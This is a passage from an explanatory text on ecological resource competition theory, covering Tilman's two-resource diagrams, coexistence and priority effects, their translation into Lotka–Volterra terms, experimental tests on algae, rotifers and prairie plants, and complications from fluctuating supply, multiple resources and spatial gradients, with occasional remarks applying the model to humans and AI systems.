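A crossing is of no use if holding the resources there would take a negative number of one consumer. Let N₁ be the number of individuals of A and N₂ the number of B. At (4, 4), the supply of each resource must equal its use:

0.25(S₁ − 4) = 0.25(N₁ + 3N₂)

0.25(S₂ − 4) = 0.25(3N₁ + N₂)

Solving these equations gives

N₁ = [3(S₂ − 4) − (S₁ − 4)] / 8

N₂ = [3(S₁ − 4) − (S₂ − 4)] / 8

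Both numbers are positive only if S₁ and S₂ are above 4 and

1/3 < (S₂ − 4)/(S₁ − 4) < 3

The fraction in the middle is the slope of the line from the crossing to the supply point. The supply points that allow coexistence therefore form a wedge with its tip at (4, 4) and edges of slope 1/3 and 3, parallel to the two consumption vectors. B alone uses the resources in the proportion given by the lower edge, A alone uses them in the proportion given by the upper edge, and a mixture of the two can match any proportion in between. If the renewal and loss rates differed, both populations would change by the same factor and the wedge would not move.

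The same wedge comes from asking whether each consumer can invade, meaning increase from a few individuals after the other has settled. When resource 2 limits A alone, A holds that resource at 4 and leaves S₁ − (S₂ − 4)/3 units of resource 1. B can invade if this is more than 4, which rearranges to

S₂ − 4 < 3(S₁ − 4)

This is the upper edge of the wedge. Repeating the calculation with A invading B gives the lower edge. At some supply points above the wedge, resource 1 limits A instead, so A holds that resource at a level of 1 and B cannot invade.

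Two species coexist if each can invade the other's equilibrium. They can sometimes coexist even if one can't invade when rare, because in some models, as Cui and colleagues point out, that species can still invade if it arrives in large numbers. Experimenters can test invasion directly. In *Coexistence theory for microbial ecology, and vice versa*, Orr, Armitage and Letten found twelve studies that had applied modern coexistence theory, developed largely by the ecologist Peter Chesson, to microbes. Nine of them used mutual invasion tests.

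### Coexistence, exclusion and priority effects

At the supply point (12, 12), the slope is 8/8 = 1, well inside the wedge, and the formulas give two individuals of each consumer. If A arrives first, it settles at 2.67 individuals and leaves the resources at (9.33, 4). A few individuals of B introduced at that point reproduce at 0.44 per day, and their population grows at 0.19 per day. As B multiplies, it draws resource 1 down to 4, and A falls by a quarter, to two individuals.

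At (6, 14), the slope is 10/2 = 5, outside the wedge. The formula for B gives −0.5 individuals, so no mixture of A and B can hold the resources at (4, 4). A alone settles at 3.33 individuals and leaves the resources at (2.67, 4). B needs 4 units of resource 1, so with only 2.67 available it reproduces at 0.18 per day and dies out. If B arrives first, it reaches 0.67 individuals and leaves the resources at (4, 13.33), where A increases at 0.28 per day and displaces B.

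In this example, resource 2 limits A and resource 1 limits B, yet A still drives B out. A has more than twice as much of resource 1 as it needs, but as it grows on the plentiful supply of resource 2, it uses so much of resource 1 that B cannot survive on what is left. Tilman marks this outcome separately on his diagrams. The example implies that even if humans and AI systems were limited by different resources, one could still drive out the other.

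Suppose the supply point is again (12, 12) but the consumption vectors are swapped, so that A uses 3 units of resource 1 and 1 of resource 2, and B the reverse. The isoclines still cross at (4, 4), and the supply point is still in the wedge. But A alone now reaches 3.67 individuals and leaves the resources at (1, 8.33). B could reproduce at only 0.08 per day there, so a small group of B would halve about every four days. By symmetry, A cannot invade an established population of B either. Whichever consumer establishes itself first therefore keeps the other out, which is called a priority effect.

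Two individuals of each would still balance the supply exactly, but the balance would not last. With 2.1 individuals of A and 1.9 of B at (4, 4), A would exclude B. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* uses the same rule to predict how populations that need nitrogen and phosphorus compete. It predicts a priority effect if the isoclines cross, the supply point lies between the consumption vectors, and each population uses more of the resource that limits the other.

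A consumer can also gain by using more than it needs. Suppose B starts using 4 units of resource 2 per new individual instead of 1, and the original vectors are otherwise unchanged, as is everything else. The lower edge of the wedge then has a slope of 4/3, and (12, 12) falls outside the wedge. B alone leaves only 1.33 units of resource 2, which is too little for A. B therefore drives A out, and B's population rises from 2 to 2.67 individuals.

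Tilman calls this hoarding, or luxury consumption. He showed that the diagram can represent it as a change in the consumption vector, although ecologists considered it a form of interference. In his illustration, B takes so much of the resource limiting A that the crossing becomes unstable and a priority effect replaces coexistence. In the example here, B would have to take more than 9 units of resource 2 per individual for this to happen.

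### Four cases and six regions

If two isoclines meet at most once, Tilman's diagram has four cases. In two of them, one species' isocline lies inside the other's, and that species wins. In the other two, the isoclines cross, and the crossing is stable or unstable depending on the consumption vectors. The Lotka–Volterra equations have the same four outcomes, but the diagram also shows the supply conditions under which each occurs.

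Tilman numbers six kinds of region on the diagram. The original A and B have a stable crossing, so all six occur.

| Region | Example supply point | Individuals of A | Individuals of B | Levels left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: neither can live | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| 2: only A can live | (2, 12) | 1 | 0 | (1, 9) |
| 3: A displaces B | (5, 20) | 4 | 0 | (1, 8) |
| 3: A displaces B | (6, 14) | 3.33 | 0 | (2.67, 4) |
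| 4: both persist | (12, 12) | 2 | 2 | (4, 4) |
| 5: B displaces A | (14, 6) | 0 | 3.33 | (4, 2.67) |
| 5: B displaces A | (20, 5) | 0 | 4 | (8, 1) |
| 6: only B can live | (12, 2) | 0 | 1 | (9, 1) |

Regions 3 and 5 each have two rows, which show the two ways a consumer can lose. At (5, 20), both consumers are short of resource 1, and A wins because it can live on less. At (6, 14), they are short of different resources. In regions 2 and 6, the missing consumer could not live even alone, so competition does not explain its absence.

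When the crossing is unstable, region 4 disappears. Tilman labels the wedge in its place "3 or 5" because either consumer may win. Cui and colleagues draw the stable and unstable crossings side by side, with the same isoclines and wedge, and the two differ only in what the consumers' bodies contain.

The populations change gradually as supply shifts from resource 2 to resource 1, with the total held at 20. At (6, 14) only A survives, and B first appears just past (7, 13). There are 2.5 individuals of A and 0.5 of B at (8, 12), then 1.5 of each at (10, 10). From (13, 7) onwards only B survives. Tilman compared such a sequence to the gradients in moisture and nutrients on hillsides.

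*Pure competition of multiple species during mixed-substrate microbial growth* describes the resource-ratio hypothesis as the prediction that one species dies out if the ratio of the two feed concentrations is too high or too low. The total supply matters too, because the wedge starts at (4, 4) rather than at the origin. The two consumers must leave 4 units of each resource behind, and those units are a smaller share of a richer supply. At (6, 14), A excludes B. Tripling both supplies to (18, 42) keeps the ratio the same but moves the supply point into the wedge, where 0.5 individuals of B persist alongside 12.5 of A.

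The same conditions apply to other classes of resource, but the wedge can have a very different shape. If two foods are perfectly substitutable and both consumers eat them in proportion to their abundance, both consumption vectors point at the origin. The wedge then shrinks to a line, and coexistence would require an impossibly exact supply. Any difference in diet widens the wedge again. Two foods can also be perfectly substitutable for A but complementary for B. Tilman shows that the isoclines may then cross at two stable points, with A winning at both ends of a gradient and B winning in the middle.

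One can also find the outcome for a single supply point without drawing the wedge. Two lines run from (12, 12) towards the axes, one with A's slope of 3 and one with B's slope of 1/3. Any resource levels that the two consumers could hold steady must lie on or between these lines. A alone settles where its line meets its isocline, at (9.33, 4), and B alone settles at (4, 9.33). The other consumer can grow at each of these points, so the two coexist. As in the usual diagrams for the Lotka–Volterra equations, the outcome follows from what each species does alone. Tilman's method has the advantage of covering every supply point in one drawing.

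### The result in Lotka–Volterra terms

Modern coexistence theory describes competition with two quantities, which ecologists usually calculate from Lotka–Volterra coefficients. Niche overlap measures how much competitors limit each other relative to how much they limit themselves. The fitness ratio compares how well each is suited to the environment they share. Orr and colleagues explain that the more two species differ in fitness, the more their niches must differ for them to coexist.

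Letten, Ke and Fukami (2017), in *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory*, translated the resource diagram into these terms. Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, set out the steps for perfectly substitutable resources. They solve for the two populations at the crossing, then rearrange the solution until it looks like the equilibrium of a Lotka–Volterra model. For species 1 that equilibrium is

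N₁ = 1/α₁₁ − (α₁₂/α₁₁)N₂

Here α₁₁ measures how much an individual of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and α₁₂ how much an individual of species 2 does. The algebra is easier for essential resources, because the balance equations at (4, 4) already have nearly the right form:

N₁ = (S₂ − 4)/3 − N₂/3

N₂ = (S₁ − 4)/3 − N₁/3

Matching the terms gives four coefficients.

| | Effect of one individual of A | Effect of one individual of B |
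|---|---|---|
| On A | α₁₁ = 3/(S₂ − 4) | α₁₂ = 1/(S₂ − 4) |
| On B | α₂₁ = 1/(S₁ − 4) | α₂₂ = 3/(S₁ − 4) |

Each consumer loses three times as much growth to an individual of its own kind as to one of the other kind. In Gause's notation, α and β are both 1/3, so an individual of B takes up a third of the place that an individual of A would.

Using Chesson's formulas, as Ke and Letten give them, the two quantities are

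niche overlap = √(α₁₂α₂₁/α₁₁α₂₂) = 1/3

fitness ratio, B to A = √(α₁₁α₁₂/α₂₂α₂₁) = (S₁ − 4)/(S₂ − 4)

The species coexist if the fitness ratio is greater than the niche overlap and less than 1 divided by the niche overlap:

1/3 < (S₁ − 4)/(S₂ − 4) < 3

This is the same wedge condition with the fraction inverted. At (12, 12) the fitness ratio is 1. At (6, 14) it is 0.2, which is too low for B to persist. With the vectors swapped, the niche overlap is 3, and stable coexistence is impossible because no fitness ratio can be both above 3 and below 1/3. A ratio between 1/3 and 3 then gives a priority effect, and outside that range one consumer always excludes the other.

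For essential resources with a crossing like this one, the niche overlap is the square root of the ratio of the slope of B's consumption vector to the slope of A's. If the two consumers used the resources in the same proportion, the overlap would be 1 and the wedge would close. If neither used any of the resource limiting the other, the overlap would be 0, the wedge would open to a right angle, and the two would coexist wherever each could live alone. Humans and AI systems would have zero overlap if producing food and water had no effect on the supply of electricity and chips, and vice versa.

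Letten and colleagues found that changing the supply ratio changes the fitness ratio, and that making the consumption vectors more alike increases niche overlap. Making the species' requirements more alike may change both niche overlap and the fitness ratio, but without a qualitative effect on coexistence. *Can coexistence theories coexist?* (2016), a blog post on their paper, explains that niche overlap rises while the difference in fitness falls, and that these changes work against each other.

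Requirements still matter. If A's break-even level for resource 2 rose from 4 to 10 while B stayed the same, the isoclines would cross at (4, 10). At a supply point of (12, 12), B alone would leave 9.33 units of resource 2, which would no longer be enough for A.

The translation also has limits. The "fitness" ratio changes whenever the supply does, so it is not a fixed property of the consumers. The coefficients also assume that resource 2 limits A and resource 1 limits B. At (5, 20), where resource 1 limits A instead, they give A a population of 5.33 when alone, but the true figure is 4. Cui and colleagues find a similar problem for substitutable resources supplied from outside, where the coefficients depend on which species are already present, so niche and fitness effects no longer separate cleanly.

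According to the blog post, niche overlap and fitness ratios help explain why species coexist, but they are not meant to predict what will happen in a new environment or with a new combination of species. The resource diagram can predict this, but it needs much more information.

### More than two consumers

A third consumer can displace two that coexist stably. Suppose C is a generalist that breaks even at 2 units of each resource and uses 2 units of each per new individual. At (4, 4), the equilibrium where A and B coexist, C would grow. With the supply point at (12, 12), it would reach five individuals and hold both resources at 2. That is too little of resource 2 for A and too little of resource 1 for B, so C would replace them both.

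A and B can still persist at other supply points. A's isocline crosses C's at (2, 4), and B's crosses C's at (4, 2). Each crossing is the tip of a wedge of supply points where the two species coexist, and in the strip between the wedges C lives alone. At the supply point (6, 14), for example, 3 individuals of A coexist with 0.5 of C. All three species can't coexist in a uniform habitat, because three isoclines on a two-resource diagram would meet at a single point only by coincidence.

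Tilman drew five species competing for two essential resources. The better a species could live on little of resource 1, the worse it could live on little of resource 2. Their isoclines cross in ten places, but only four crossings are stable equilibria, and each allows two species to coexist. More species can share a habitat if supply varies from spot to spot, which Tilman showed as a circle around the average supply point. The circle covered regions where two species could live in a rich habitat, three in a poorer one, and all five in a still poorer one, because these regions lie closer together near the origin. Very poor habitats support few species, so he expected diversity to peak in moderately poor ones.

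The number of species that can coexist also depends on the class of resource. Tilman found that if every species switches between the two resources, using only the better one at any moment, only two species can coexist, however much the habitat varies. He took this to mean that a place should have no more species of switching pollinators than it has distinct kinds of flower.

In *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation*, Blumenthal and Mehta (2023) modelled five species living on two substitutable resources that regrow. As they changed the supply, the survivors went from species 5 alone to 5 and 1, then 1 alone, then 1 and 4, and finally 4 alone. Species 2 and 3 never survived, and species 4 and 5 never coexisted.

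Blumenthal and Mehta also found a way to determine these results from the species' traits. They plot each species as a point whose coordinates show how much it gets from each resource relative to what it needs to maintain itself. They then draw the tightest outline without dents around these points and their projections onto the axes. A species at a corner of the outline can survive under some resource supply, and two species joined by an edge can coexist under some resource supply. A species inside the outline always loses. The method also works with more resources. They demonstrate it with 20 species and three resources, where the outline becomes a solid with flat faces.

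Stability is harder to judge with many resources. Altieri (2025), in *Les Houches Lectures on Theoretical Ecology*, restates the three conditions for two species and notes that it becomes particularly difficult to tell whether each species consumes relatively more of the resource that matters most for its growth. According to Cui and colleagues, populations of three or more species with three or more essential resources may also cycle or fluctuate chaotically instead of settling.

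## How the two-resource predictions have fared in experiments

To test the resource diagram fairly, an experimenter first grows each species alone, measures what it needs and uses, and draws the diagram from those measurements. The experimenter then grows the species together in the same vessel or plot, at several supply points, to see which survive. The diagram must come first because anyone who already knows the survivors can usually find a diagram to match. Most tests that meet this standard used microscopic organisms, and an early one with two algae is still among the clearest.

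### Two diatoms on phosphate and silicate

Diatoms are single-celled algae that build their shells from silica, so they need silicate as well as the phosphate that all algae need. In 1976, Tilman and Kilham measured how two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, grow when one of these nutrients is scarce. In short-lived cultures, they related growth to the nutrient in the water, as the Monod curve does. In longer-running cultures, they related it to the nutrient stored inside the cells. With both methods, *Asterionella* grew better when phosphate was scarce, and *Cyclotella* grew better when silicate was scarce.

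This trade-off came from differences in how the two species used the nutrients after taking them up. *Asterionella* was almost ten times as efficient as *Cyclotella* at turning the phosphate inside its cells into growth. The species did not differ significantly in the concentration at which their uptake of either nutrient reached half its maximum, so a study that measured only those concentrations could easily have missed the trade-off.

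Tilman then grew the two together at a loss rate of 0.25 per day, about 30% of either species' maximum growth rate. At this loss rate their isoclines cross where the water holds 0.2 micromoles of phosphate and 1.9 micromoles of silicate per litre. *Asterionella* is short of silicate there, and it uses 87 units of silicate for every unit of phosphate. *Cyclotella* is short of phosphate and uses only 6.2 units of silicate per unit of phosphate. Each species therefore uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits it, so the crossing should be stable. With S_Si and S_P for the supply levels of silicate and phosphate, both species should persist if S_P is above 0.2, S_Si is above 1.9 and

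6.2 < (S_Si − 1.9)/(S_P − 0.2) < 87

The table works this out for four levels of phosphate, in micromoles per litre. *Cyclotella* should win below the range and *Asterionella* above it.

| Phosphate supply | Silicate supply at which both should persist | As a ratio of silicate to phosphate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 to 28 | 7.5 to 56 |
| 1 | 6.9 to 72 | 6.9 to 72 |
| 2 | 13 to 159 | 6.5 to 79 |
| 5 | 32 to 420 | 6.3 to 84 |

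The results agreed closely with the predictions. *Asterionella* dominated when silicate was abundant relative to phosphate, *Cyclotella* dominated when silicate was relatively scarce, and both persisted in between. *Cyclotella* won at a supply point with 9.8 micromoles of phosphate and 15 of silicate, where the fraction in the formula was only 1.4, far outside the wedge on *Cyclotella*'s side.

Inside the wedge, the two species divide the nutrients very unequally. If the supply is 1 micromole of phosphate and 20 of silicate, the diatoms must together use 22.6 units of silicate per unit of phosphate to keep the nutrient concentrations at the crossing. They can do this only if *Asterionella* takes about a fifth of the phosphate and nearly four fifths of the silicate.

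Knowing only which diatom coped better with which shortage, one could have guessed the winners at the two extremes. The diagram's main contribution is to predict where the boundaries lie, and this experiment was a fairly easy test of that because the consumption slopes differ by a factor of 14, which makes the wedge wide. In the terms of modern coexistence theory, the niche overlap is about 0.27, a little lower than for consumers A and B. The boundaries also moved slightly between Tilman's 1977 and 1980 versions because he used different maximum growth rates, so outcomes are hardest to predict for supply points near a boundary.

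The slope of 87 may not hold at other loss rates either. Tilman and Kilham found that the diatoms store extra phosphate when they can, *Asterionella* more than *Cyclotella*. The amount stored depends strongly on how fast they grow, so a consumption vector measured in one environment may be wrong for another.

Tilman also used the model to predict the relative abundance of the two diatoms along a natural gradient of silicate and phosphate in Lake Michigan, and it explained over 70% of the variation. He had to assume that both species died at the same rate and that the nutrients were near steady state. The fit is impressive given those assumptions, but it is weaker evidence than the culture experiments because other conditions may also have changed along the gradient.

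### More algae, and a tie

*Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae* (Tilman 1981) reports a larger experiment, which paired four diatoms in all six possible ways and varied the ratio of silicate to phosphate. Tilman had again measured each species' requirements by growing it alone. The results "often agreed" with the diagram, a more cautious conclusion than the one for the first pair.

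*Tabellaria* lost to each of the other three species at every ratio, as predicted. *Synedra* coexisted with *Asterionella* at intermediate ratios, and also with *Fragilaria*. These pairs best fit the idea of a trade-off, since *Synedra* needed more silicate than either rival. All four species had very similar phosphate requirements, so the difference in phosphate must have been small.

*Asterionella* and *Fragilaria* coexisted at every ratio Tilman tried because neither could exclude the other, not because different nutrients limited them. Their silicate requirements were identical as far as he could measure. The theory has no mechanism that would restore the balance between two such species after a disturbance, whereas two species inside a wedge recover.

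Coexistence is also hard to distinguish from slow exclusion. In the single-resource example, B's R* is four times A's, and B's population eventually halves every four days. If B's R* were only 10% higher than A's, each halving would take about 40 days, which could easily be mistaken for coexistence in an experiment lasting a few weeks. A mutual invasion test is a better way to tell the two apart.

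Tilman chose the species of algae in these experiments. Sommer, in *Nitrate- and silicate-competition among antarctic phytoplankton*, instead started with the natural mixture of drifting algae in water from the Drake Passage, between South America and Antarctica. The algae competed for silicate and nitrate at supply ratios from 2.6:1 to 425:1 and at three dilution rates. Sommer had Monod curves for five of the species and found only minor deviations from the predictions based on them. The test was demanding because a species with unknown requirements could have taken over, and because changing the dilution rate changes the rate at which algae are lost, and therefore every species' R*, so the same curves had to predict the outcome at all three rates.

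### Rotifers and their food

Animals more often face substitutable resources, and the width of the coexistence wedge then depends on how much the two species' diets differ. Experimenters therefore have to measure what each species eats as well as what it needs.

*Mechanistic resource competition theory applied to laboratory experiments with zooplankton* (Rothhaupt, 1988) was the first study to show that the approach works for zooplankton. Rothhaupt fed two species of algae to two rotifers, *Brachionus rubens* and *Brachionus calyciflorus*, which are microscopic animals that graze on algae. A graphical model correctly predicted the outcome in 11 of 12 cases. If each case could end in a win for either rotifer or in coexistence, random guessing would do that well about once in 21,000 attempts. As with the diatoms, this somewhat overstates the achievement, because one could guess without a diagram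 that a rotifer will do well when most of the food is the kind it lives on best. Still, 11 of 12 is a good score, and the result extended the theory from plants to animals.

A later experiment on related rotifers supported the predictions less clearly. Ciros-Perez, Carmona and Serra (2001), in *Resource competition between sympatric sibling rotifer species*, studied three closely related *Brachionus* species from brackish ponds on Spain's Mediterranean coast. The three usually succeed one another through the seasons but can also coexist for long periods. The researchers measured how each species' feeding and population growth responded to two algae of different sizes, applied Tilman's models, and then grew the rotifers in pairs.

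When the food consisted mostly of one alga, the predicted species won. In some of the other conditions, the models predicted a priority effect, but the two rotifers coexisted. Ciros-Perez and colleagues hypothesized that their method caused the mismatch. They had replaced part of the culture at intervals, so the food supply rose and fell, while the diagram assumes a steady one. This explanation is reasonable, though Sommer's algae also grew in cultures of this kind and deviated little from prediction. The prediction of a priority effect still failed, even if the cause was the experimental conditions and not the reasoning behind the diagram.

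The measurements also showed no clear tendency for larger rotifers to do better on larger algae, in either feeding rates or population growth. An ecologist therefore could not predict the trade-off from body size alone.

### Phosphorus and light, without the trade-off

Algae that get plenty of nutrients grow dense and shade each other, so light can become their limiting resource. Ecologists had reason to expect a trade-off, with some species better at living on little phosphorus and others in dim light. Passarge and colleagues (2006), in *Competition for nutrients and light*, looked for this trade-off in five species of freshwater phytoplankton. They grew each species alone in chemostats, some short of phosphorus and some short of light, and used the results to set the parameters of a model of competition for both. They then grew species together at phosphorus levels from very low to very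 high.

The populations in all the competition experiments changed as the model had predicted. Yet every experiment ended with one species excluding its competitors, because the expected trade-off between competing for phosphorus and competing for light did not exist. Species that competed well for one also competed well for the other, so changing the supply could not help the losing species.

Judging from the traits they had measured, Passarge and colleagues expected that such a trade-off, if it did turn up in other species, would produce a priority effect. They concluded that stable coexistence through competition for phosphorus and light is probably rare, and unlikely to explain the great variety of algae in natural waters. They also found that competition was no more intense at high phosphorus levels than at low ones, and sometimes less so.

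This is the most useful result in the record for anyone who wants to apply the theory to new consumers. The experiments strongly support the claim that the diagram's predictions are correct when the measurements are right, but they provide no support for a claim easily confused with it, that two consumers facing two limiting resources will tend to coexist.

Light may still allow coexistence if it counts as more than one resource. Burson (2019) examined North Sea phytoplankton with either nitrogen or phosphorus in short supply. Species coexisted while a single nutrient limited them, which Burson attributes to their absorbing different colours of light. Someone who had measured only the nutrients would have predicted exclusion. The number of limiting resources therefore also has to be determined empirically, and missing one can make the theory look wrong when the actual error is an incomplete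 list of resources.

### Eleven years on the prairie

Comparable tests on land are rare because prairie perennials take years to displace one another, while algae and rotifers pass through many generations in an experiment of ordinary length. Dybzinski and Tilman (2007), in *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, followed eight pairings of six prairie species for 11 years. In single-species plots, they measured the lowest soil nitrate level at which each species could persist (its R*) and the lowest light level (which they called I*).

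The species' resource requirements correctly predicted the outcome in all eight pairs. In six, one species had both the lower R* and the lower I*, and it excluded the other. In the remaining two, one species had the lower R* and the other had the lower I*, and both persisted.

The experimental evidence supports the theory's predictions of exclusion better than its predictions of coexistence. Only two pairs coexisted, and Dybzinski and Tilman wrote that it was unclear whether competition for resources alone was responsible. Apparent coexistence could also be slow exclusion, since exclusion took longer in pairs whose R* or I* values were closer together. Two species may not coexist even if each has the lower requirement for a different resource.

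That pattern in the timing is good evidence for the mechanism. Differences in R* affected the speed of exclusion more in soils low in nitrogen, where nitrate should be the main constraint, and differences in I* affected it more in nitrogen-rich soils, where dense growth leaves little light. This would be hard to explain if something unrelated to nitrate and light had determined which species won. Dybzinski and Tilman also ruled out two other explanations, that the plants differed in starting abundance and that the species were equal competitors whose numbers drifted by chance.

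The plots were much simpler than a real prairie, with uniform soil, dense seeding, regular water, and little disturbance or grazing. Most pairs lost a species under these conditions, so the many plants that share a natural prairie probably coexist partly for other reasons.

### How strong the record is

Ecologists have disagreed in print about how strongly this evidence supports the theory. In *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) defended their review from two years earlier, which covered 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or his 1982 book. They found that relatively few of these papers contained a well-designed test. Most of the tests used freshwater algae or other organisms that make their own food, in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. A majority of the well-conducted experiments supported the theory.

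The low yield doesn't count much against the theory, because papers that cite a well-known theory seldom test it. The dispute was over the much smaller group of papers that tested whether the species with the lowest R* wins. Miller and colleagues had counted eight in favour of this prediction and five against. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, knew some of the five and re-examined all 13 papers. They judged that 12 supported the prediction and that the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They added that the review had left out many more supporting experiments on microbes and aquatic organisms.

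A change from eight supporting papers to 12 is large for a set of 13, which suggests that deciding whether an experiment supports the theory takes a good deal of judgement. Both sides still thought that the evidence mostly favoured the R* prediction, so they disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Wilson and colleagues claimed strong support only for bacteria, phytoplankton and zooplankton.

Miller and colleagues also found that many of the theory's predictions, especially those about supply and consumption rates, had too few tests to support general conclusions, and the recount does not change this. Coexistence on two resources depends on these rates, so the predictions that matter most for sharing a habitat have less evidence behind them than the rest of the theory.

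Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) were later more confident, describing the resource-ratio prediction as extensively tested in highly controlled experiments. They cited seven such studies: one on bacteria, three on phytoplankton, two on zooplankton and one on land plants. One of the seven is the Spanish rotifer experiment, in which a predicted priority effect did not appear. They also cited three field studies. This is a respectable body of work, but it provides little evidence about organisms larger than rotifers.

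Brauer and colleagues noted a continuing debate over whether the ratio of nutrients or their total amount determines which algae live in a lake. In their analysis, the ratio determines this in nutrient-poor water, and the total amount does in nutrient-rich water. This fits the finding that algae in nutrient-rich water can run short of light, in which case the ratio of two nutrients no longer describes what limits them.

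Trade-offs were less common in these experiments than the standard drawing of two crossing isoclines might suggest. *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella* had a clear trade-off, but among six pairs of Lake Michigan diatoms and eight pairs of prairie plants, only four of the 14 coexisted in a way that fits one. The five species competing for phosphorus and light had no trade-off. A trade-off between humans and AI systems would also need to be checked, even though they differ far more than two diatoms do. An AI system can do without food but may still use a lot of what food production requires, and placing it on the diagram requires measuring that use.

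## Assumptions that decide whether coexistence holds

The diagram assumes a steady supply, two limiting resources, a uniform habitat, and consumers with fixed requirements that affect each other only by using up resources. Changing any of these assumptions can make coexistence possible where the diagram rules it out, or prevent it where the diagram allows it. For example, a fluctuating food supply may explain why two of the rotifers studied by Ciros-Perez and colleagues coexisted, contrary to the diagram's prediction.

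### Fluctuating supply

The supply rule a(S − R) treats S as a constant. If S varies, for example because rain washes nutrients into a lake in pulses, each consumer's growth only has to match its losses on average, so two consumers with different R* values may both persist on one resource.

Consumer A has an R* of 1. The faster consumer from the single-resource example (r = 2, K = 9), here called D, has an R* of about 1.3. Ecologists call a consumer like A a gleaner and one like D an opportunist. A wins under a steady supply. The two consumers' net growth rates per day are as follows:

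| Resource level R | Consumer A | Consumer D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | +0.52 | +0.80 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the resource jumps between two levels. If it is at 10 for 17% of the time and at 0.5 for the rest when A grows alone, A breaks even and a few individuals of D increase at about 0.02 per day. If it is at 3 for a sixth of the time and at 1 for the rest when D grows alone, D breaks even and a few individuals of A increase at 0.04 per day. Each can then invade the other, so both persist on one resource. They coexist only because the resource level is steadier under D than under A. If it also swung between 0.5 and 10 under D, D would exclude A.

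The best evidence comes from algae. Dozens of species share the same water although only a few nutrients are scarce, which ecologists call the paradox of the plankton. Sommer (1984), in *The paradox of the plankton*, reported that fluctuations in phosphorus maintained the diversity of algae in flow-through cultures. According to the review *Freshwater phytoplankton diversity*, the method was to add one key nutrient in pulses, which kept several species together even though they competed for the same resource. The review also attributes only a small part of algal diversity to limitation by different nutrients.

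Fluctuations can also help through the storage effect, which *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* describes as a population's ability to store gains from good periods for use in bad ones. For example, seeds can lie dormant through a drought. If different species have their good years at different times, each can recover from low numbers.

### Three or more resources

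Consumers can also create fluctuations themselves. According to *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, Koch showed in a 1974 model that two consumers could coexist on one living resource by oscillating. In 1999, Huisman and Weissing found that many consumers could coexist this way on a few resources, even with a constant supply. They used the same equations as the diagram, with the minimum rule extended to more than two resources. These equations lead to a steady state with one or two essential resources, but may not with three.

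A three-species case of their model shows why. All three species have a maximum growth rate of 1 per day and a loss rate of 0.25, and each resource has a supply level of 120.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource 1 needed to break even | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Resource 2 needed to break even | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Resource 3 needed to break even | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Resource 1 used per new individual | 2 | 4 | 3 |
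| Resource 2 used per new individual | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource 3 used per new individual | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When X grows alone, it is limited by resource 3 and holds it at 3 units. That is too little for Z, but Y needs only 1 unit, so Y increases at 0.25 per day and replaces X. Y then holds resource 1 at 3 units, which is too little for X but enough for Z. Z replaces Y and holds resource 2 at 3 units, which lets X return. No species disappears, because the declining species takes 14 days to halve and the increasing one doubles in under three.

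The system also has a balance point with 4 units of each resource and 12.9 individuals of each species, but it is unstable because each species uses least of the resource it needs most. With two species, the same mismatch produces a priority effect, but here none of the three species can keep out both of the others, so the populations cycle.

Oscillations let more species coexist. In Huisman and Weissing's simulations, nine species coexisted on three resources and 12 on five. With five resources the fluctuations could be chaotic, meaning the pattern never repeated and tiny initial differences grew until they changed the whole sequence. In *The paradox of the plankton* (Kenitz, Williams and colleagues, 2013), more than half of the solutions oscillated or were chaotic, based on sets of 1,000 model runs. How often this happens in nature depends on whether real species have suitable combinations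 of traits. According to Altieri, populations in a model with regrowing, substitutable resources settle if consumers deplete the resources in the same pattern as they benefit from them, and may cycle if the patterns differ.

Experiments have found chaos, but they do not clearly show that competition for nutrients caused it. The review of biodiversity mechanisms cites chaos among microbes in chemostats (Becks and colleagues, 2005) and in a plankton community from the Baltic Sea that fluctuated chaotically for six years (Benincà and colleagues, 2008). *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* (Telesh, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) found signs of chaos in a yearlong controlled experiment with replicated tanks. The signs appeared at several levels of the food web, so grazing may have contributed as much as competition.

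In the marine model from *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* (Occhipinti, Solidoro and colleagues, 2025), a regular seasonal temperature cycle made populations fluctuate chaotically only if they were already oscillating, but random temperature variation could also cause chaos.

### Space and movement

The equations for a stirred vessel have no position in them. Ryabov and Blasius add depth, z, and a term for the movement of individuals:

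∂Nᵢ/∂t = (fᵢ − mᵢ)Nᵢ + δᵢ × ∂²Nᵢ/∂z²

Here δᵢ measures how quickly individuals of species i spread, and the resource levels inside fᵢ change with depth. In the paper's example, light enters the water from above and a nutrient from below. Algae grow best in a layer in between, where there is enough of both.

Suppose one species occupies such a layer, and a newcomer needs twice as much of the nutrient but half as much light. If the nutrient doubles with every 5 metres of depth, the top of the newcomer's layer is 5 metres deeper than the resident's. If light halves every 10 metres, the bottom is 10 metres deeper. The newcomer's layer is then 5 metres thicker than the resident's, so the newcomer can invade. If the resident absorbed enough light to make it halve every 3 metres instead, the newcomer's layer would be 2 metres thinner and the invasion would fail.

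In this example, the resident keeps the newcomer out by depleting light, the resource for which it has the higher requirement. In a stirred vessel, depleting mainly light would let the newcomer in. Ryabov and Blasius find that the consumption condition reverses on a gradient, where two species with a trade-off coexist if each depletes relatively more of the resource that limits it less. The opposite pattern tends to produce a priority effect.

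Doubling a species' maximum growth rate and loss rate together leaves its R* unchanged, so it doesn't affect which species wins in a uniform vessel. On a gradient, however, a species with both rates raised this way can invade even if it needs more of both resources than the resident does.

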